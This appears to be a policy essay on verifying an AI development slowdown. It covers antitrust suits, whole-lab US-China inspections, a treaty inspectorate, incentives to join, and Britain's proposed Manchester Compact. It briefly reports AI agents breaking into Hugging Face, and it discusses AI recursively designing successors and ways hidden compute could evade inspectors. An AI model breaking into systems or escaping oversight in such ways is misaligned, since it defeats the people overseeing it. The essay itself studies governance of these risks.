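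On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. They still have to show that the four companies made an agreement, which executives' public praise for the same idea does not necessarily prove.

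Antitrust officials have been unsympathetic to a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, and called the combination "moat-digging" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies can collaborate legitimately on safety without an exemption (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*).

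Kanter is probably right about warnings and technical help. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI companies could share attack methods, model flaws and incident reports in a similar way. But the agencies' statement does not cover agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them.

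The Justice Department could offer more certainty through business review letters, in which it tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. It relaunched these letters in July 2026, but the next month it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter also would not stop consumers or state governments from suing. A bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt the sharing of threat information but would again leave out the pace of development (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

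Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring every frontier developer to stop when its models reach specified capabilities, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He also considers this the least likely solution in the near term. Until such a law passes, a company can invite evaluators to check a limit it chose for itself, but it cannot safely make that limit depend on a promise from its rivals.

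### Competitors' secrets and companies that stay out

OpenAI and Anthropic were able to test each other's models in 2025 without revealing much, because the models were already on sale. To verify a limit on the pace of AI development, a rival's engineers would need to read job logs, research plans and perhaps training code, and they would take that knowledge back to their own company. Knowing a competitor's release dates and training budget could also help companies coordinate in ways unrelated to safety, so the inspections might create an antitrust problem.

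A shared auditor could assign a separate team to each company and tell the others only whether that company had complied. This would protect secrets fairly well, but the other companies would have to trust the verdict without examining the evidence, much as countries without nuclear weapons had to trust the two superpowers' inspections of each other.

Companies outside the pact are a bigger difficulty, because they gain the most when everyone else slows down. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to take part in a joint limit, according to Hoffman's *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (2026). To address this, Amodei proposes regulation covering every American frontier developer, including those unwilling to cooperate, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

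Regulation could also burden small developers outside the race. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through complicated certification, while startups and open-source developers do not. A threshold like California's would exempt most of them. They would still have reason to want a say in the standards, because the large companies could write rules that a startup could not afford to follow once it grew past the threshold. A standards body could give small developers seats before it subjects them to inspection. Membership would then be unequal in their favour, but they could do little to abuse it as long as the large developers did not need their votes.

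### Should companies set the pace?

Some critics object to letting AI companies decide how fast AI should develop. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel that would benefit Anthropic. Townhall's opinion piece *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) argues that a slowdown would freeze competition and prop up the two leading companies. These critics disagree about how much the government should do, but they all note that the companies asking for a limit are already in the lead.

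The companies' self-interest is a good reason for someone else to set the limit, but it does not show that no limit is needed. Former FTC chair Lina Khan argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Those laws work best after a company has sold something, but most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

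A limit set by law would address much of the criticism and remove most of the antitrust problem. The companies would still influence the details, since they know the most about their own systems, but they would have to argue for their preferences to people they did not appoint.

### American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's companies

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposed whole-lab inspection as a solution. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks suggested the basic idea. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies and data centres, where they could question employees and examine hardware. They could also read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but could not change anything.

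The inspectors would first look for AI systems that were designing their successors with little human help. They could start with the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were capabilities research. Governments could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or forbid the agents to start training runs. If a deal covered post-training, inspectors could measure how much that training improved a model and allow it only in approved fields, such as resistance to misuse.

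The US and Chinese governments would hold all the seats. The companies would be inspected but have no vote, and other countries would have to rely on what Washington and Beijing told them. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so even a deal between two states would probably need British consent, as the INF Treaty needed the consent of countries that hosted missiles.

The proposal depends on four premises:

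1. AI companies already keep the records that inspectors would need.
2. Inspectors could find any large amount of hidden computing.
3. Rival states can steal the companies' secrets anyway, so inspection would cost little.
4. Both governments fear the same harms and would want each other to slow down.

According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies log every experiment and record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. But the companies control which records outsiders receive. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI at first gave an incomplete set of transcripts even to the assessors it had invited. A government that wanted to cheat could tell a company to keep a second set of systems off the main network. Inspectors would need to collect logs directly from the machines and compare them with the number of chips on site. AI Frontiers suggests using AI agents to help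 search the large volume of records, though the Hugging Face investigators found such agents unreliable.

The second premise is plausible for large projects. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could compare production and sales records with the chips they had counted, then look for missing ones with satellite images and electricity data. But small errors would matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two countries have 10 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them. The other 200,000 could finish a training run of 2.9 million chip-days, the size used earlier to test Anthropic's delay, in about two weeks. They would draw a few hundred megawatts, which would be hard to hide in one place but much easier to hide across twenty ordinary data centres, although spreading the chips out would also slow the training.

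Inspectors who rely on supply records may miss some of the chips a developer uses. Amodei asked Washington in September to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Smuggled chips are missing from the supply records, and rented chips may be in a country that has not joined the deal.

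The argument about secrets is the weakest. Employees do change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems, and both governments have capable spies. AI Frontiers also makes the good point that a country gains less by racing ahead in secret if a rival will soon learn any new method. But spies get fragments, often late, and may get caught, while inspectors would have legal access to nearly everything as it happened. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR, an evaluator it chose, and under this plan it would have to open its code to Chinese officials.

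AI Frontiers compares the plan to the decades in which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads. Those inspectors had much narrower access, and the Americans at the Votkinsk factory never went inside. Inspecting a whole lab is closer to letting Soviet officials read an American missile designer's files.

Under the proposal's fallback, if one country refused or expelled inspectors, the other could still slow its AI development by restricting or sabotaging its chip supply, corrupting its training data or attacking its chips with malicious software. This makes the inspectors' access more dangerous, because anyone who had spent a year inspecting the company would know where such an attack would do the most harm. Beijing has reason to take this risk seriously, since the United States used UN monitoring equipment to spy on Iraq's military.

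The evidence for shared fear is mixed. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, China published an updated safety framework on 14 September that described a tendency toward recursive self-improvement and raised the question of whether AI's speed and direction might exceed human control. Amodei worries about the same thing. But two governments can fear the same accident and still disagree about who should slow down to prevent it. AI Frontiers expects agreement only if severe instability changes the politics, though that forecast could easily be wrong.

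A narrower deal would have a better chance. Inspectors could count chips, take job records directly from the machines and examine the code of only the largest jobs, in a secure room on the host's premises. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* advocates checking specific claims while companies withhold their model weights and training data. Amodo has a commercial interest because it builds equipment for this, but the same principle worked at Votkinsk. Inspectors would miss some forbidden research that used little computing, but each government would expose far less for its rival to steal.

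### A treaty organisation for many states

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI projects might eventually need something like an IAEA, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon said he favoured the idea. Andersson Sundén and colleagues ask what kind of inspectorate an AI treaty would need, setting aside whether governments could agree on one. They oppose using the IAEA itself and propose a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW in its dealings with industry and on the nuclear test-ban organisation in its technical design.

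Its work would have three layers. A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and information that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the network found an anomaly or a member asked. Finally, some computing anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

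The test-ban organisation's monitoring system, designed for 337 facilities, has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. But the organisation cannot carry out on-site inspections until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force, and the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification is required have not ratified it. An AI monitoring network might likewise operate for years while inspectors have no right to enter a building.

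Automatic triggers would also produce false alarms. Suppose the network checks 400 data centres every week, or 20,800 checks a year, and one centre hides a forbidden training run for eight weeks. All the numbers are invented, and the weekly checks are independent:

| Setting | False alarms per year | Chance of an alarm in any week of the hidden run | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|---|---|
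| Sensitive | 208 (1% of checks) | 20% | 83% |
| Cautious | 21 (0.1% of checks) | 5% | 34% |

An organisation with the IAEA's workload could handle 208 false alarms a year, but they would be less acceptable if each one exposed a company's secrets. The organisation could first ask the operator to explain the anomaly, and send inspectors only if the explanation failed. Whoever chose the alarm's setting would have as much influence as someone with a vote on opening inspections, and the most advanced countries would probably insist on choosing it. An alarm also can't force a country to admit inspectors.

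States without frontier developers would gain information from such an organisation. Most of them now rely on what the companies publish and what American or Chinese officials choose to share. As members, they could see the network's warnings and inspectors' findings, and could request inspections themselves. They might also get help preparing for dangerous models before criminals obtained them.

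Member states' say in decisions would depend on the organisation's rules. If it copied the IAEA's board, which reserves seats for the most technologically advanced countries, the United States and China would always have seats and most members usually would not. Countries that host foreign companies' data centres would be in a particularly awkward position, because they would have to admit inspectors even though the important decisions about the computing were made elsewhere.

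### Who would join?

A party has reason to join if membership leaves it better off than staying out. This can be written as a test:

d × R − C − S > O

R is the value to the party of everyone else's restraint if they all kept their promises, and d is the chance that inspection makes them do so. C is what the party loses by restraining itself, including any lead it gives up, and S is what it loses from the secrets that inspection exposes. O is what the party expects if it stays outside. All values are relative to a world with no agreement.

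This table applies the test, with invented numbers, to three countries, one with the leading developers, one that is a close rival and one with no frontier developer. Each column assumes that the other two countries join.

| | Leader | Close rival | No developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' restraint, if certain (R) | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Chance that it holds (d) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Expected value of others' restraint | 42 | 56 | 35 |
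| Cost of own restraint (C) | 35 | 25 | 2 |
| Cost of exposed secrets (S) | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Value of joining | −8 | 26 | 32 |
| Value of staying outside (O) | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Joins? | No | Yes | No |

The leader and its rival gain nothing by staying outside the agreement, because it would collapse if either refused to join. The third country wants the agreement to succeed, but it refuses to join because it is slightly better off staying outside and still benefiting from the other two's restraint. Better inspection would not persuade it to join, because that would raise the value of staying outside as much as the value of joining.

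Its absence could matter, because a developer that wanted to avoid inspection might relocate or rent data centres there. The leader's refusal matters more, because it ends the agreement. The leader would join if the chance that others kept their promises rose above 83%, or if a frightening incident raised the value it placed on their restraint from 60 to at least 72. AI Frontiers predicts roughly this second change.

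Negotiators could instead change the terms. Suppose better protection for secrets cuts the leader's losses by 10 points and the rival's by 2, without weakening inspection. Giving every member a vote is worth 2 points to the country with no developer but takes 2 from the leader, which the others could outvote. Shared benefits, such as cheap members-only access to safe models, are worth 5 points to the country with no developer and take 1 from each of the other two.

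| Terms | Leader | Close rival | No developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original deal | −8 | +26 | −3 |
| Votes for all | −10 | +26 | −1 |
| Shared benefits | −9 | +25 | +2 |
| Protected secrets | +2 | +28 | −3 |
| Protected secrets and shared benefits | +1 | +27 | +2 |
| All three changes | −1 | +27 | +4 |

Each figure is how much better off a party is inside than outside. Everyone joins if the deal protects secrets and shares benefits, but the leader stays out if it also includes equal votes. Other numbers would give other results, and a country with no developer might care much more about a vote than this one does. Still, the leader would lose less from a vote that only let members open inspections or see findings than from one that let them impose penalties. If narrower access cut the chance that others kept their promises from 70% to 65%, the leader would again stay out, because it would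 be 1 point worse off inside even with its secrets protected and no benefits to share.

The test also explains Zuckerberg's position. A pact among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could survive without Meta, so Meta could stay outside and catch up while the others waited. A government could make staying out less attractive through fines or a ban on unlicensed training, neither of which companies can impose on a competitor.

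### Washington and Beijing

The American government has so far shown little interest in restraint. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins. A day later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. The White House accord that followed at the end of September set no limit on the pace of AI development.

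Trump's advisers disagree more than his statements suggest. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have pushed for more government scrutiny. In May the White House AI adviser David Sacks persuaded Trump, who later signed a weaker version, to scrap an order for extended government reviews of AI models. Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk then helped stall a plan for an industry-funded regulator. Musk had publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, so a company's general support for restraint is poor evidence that it will accept a particular inspector.

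Chinese officials and state media read the American debate as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's essay gave them grounds for this by also asking Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. China Daily compared the proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Experts interviewed in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) thought that Washington's supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

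China's objection is strongest against Amodei's second step, which excludes China, and the order of his steps makes the objection harder to answer. If democracies wrote the limits before asking China to accept them, China would face a finished agreement it had not helped draft, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined only in 1992. China Daily nevertheless supported cooperation between the two countries where neither could manage the consequences alone.

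The United States and China agreed on something much smaller at a summit in Washington in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. Neither announcement mentions inspections. A channel could still help with one problem that inspectors would face. If American satellite images showed an unexplained data centre, officials could ask about it privately before anyone made an accusation. But Beijing might not answer truthfully, and it would have no duty to let anyone check.

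### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement that includes independent checks. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign the agreement, called the "Manchester Compact", at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents promptly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public benefits from the technology.

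Burnham argued that elected governments should shape AI's future, which addresses critics' objection to companies doing so. The aims do not yet specify who would choose the independent experts, what the experts could see or who would act on their reports. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. These could settle who chooses the experts and what they can see, at least for developers that accept the standards.

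The G20 has no inspectors or courts, and it works by consensus, so either the United States or China, both members, could weaken the compact before signing it. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and the American counterpart of Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The compact is therefore more likely to produce common standards for evaluators than a right to send them on inspections.

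Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Most governments have nobody who could test a frontier model, so this help might persuade a country without a developer to take part. But he did not make the offer conditional on joining the compact, which gives governments less reason to sign. Britain could keep basic safety advice open to everyone and reserve some services, such as joint evaluations and early access to findings, for countries that agree to admit inspectors to their data centres.
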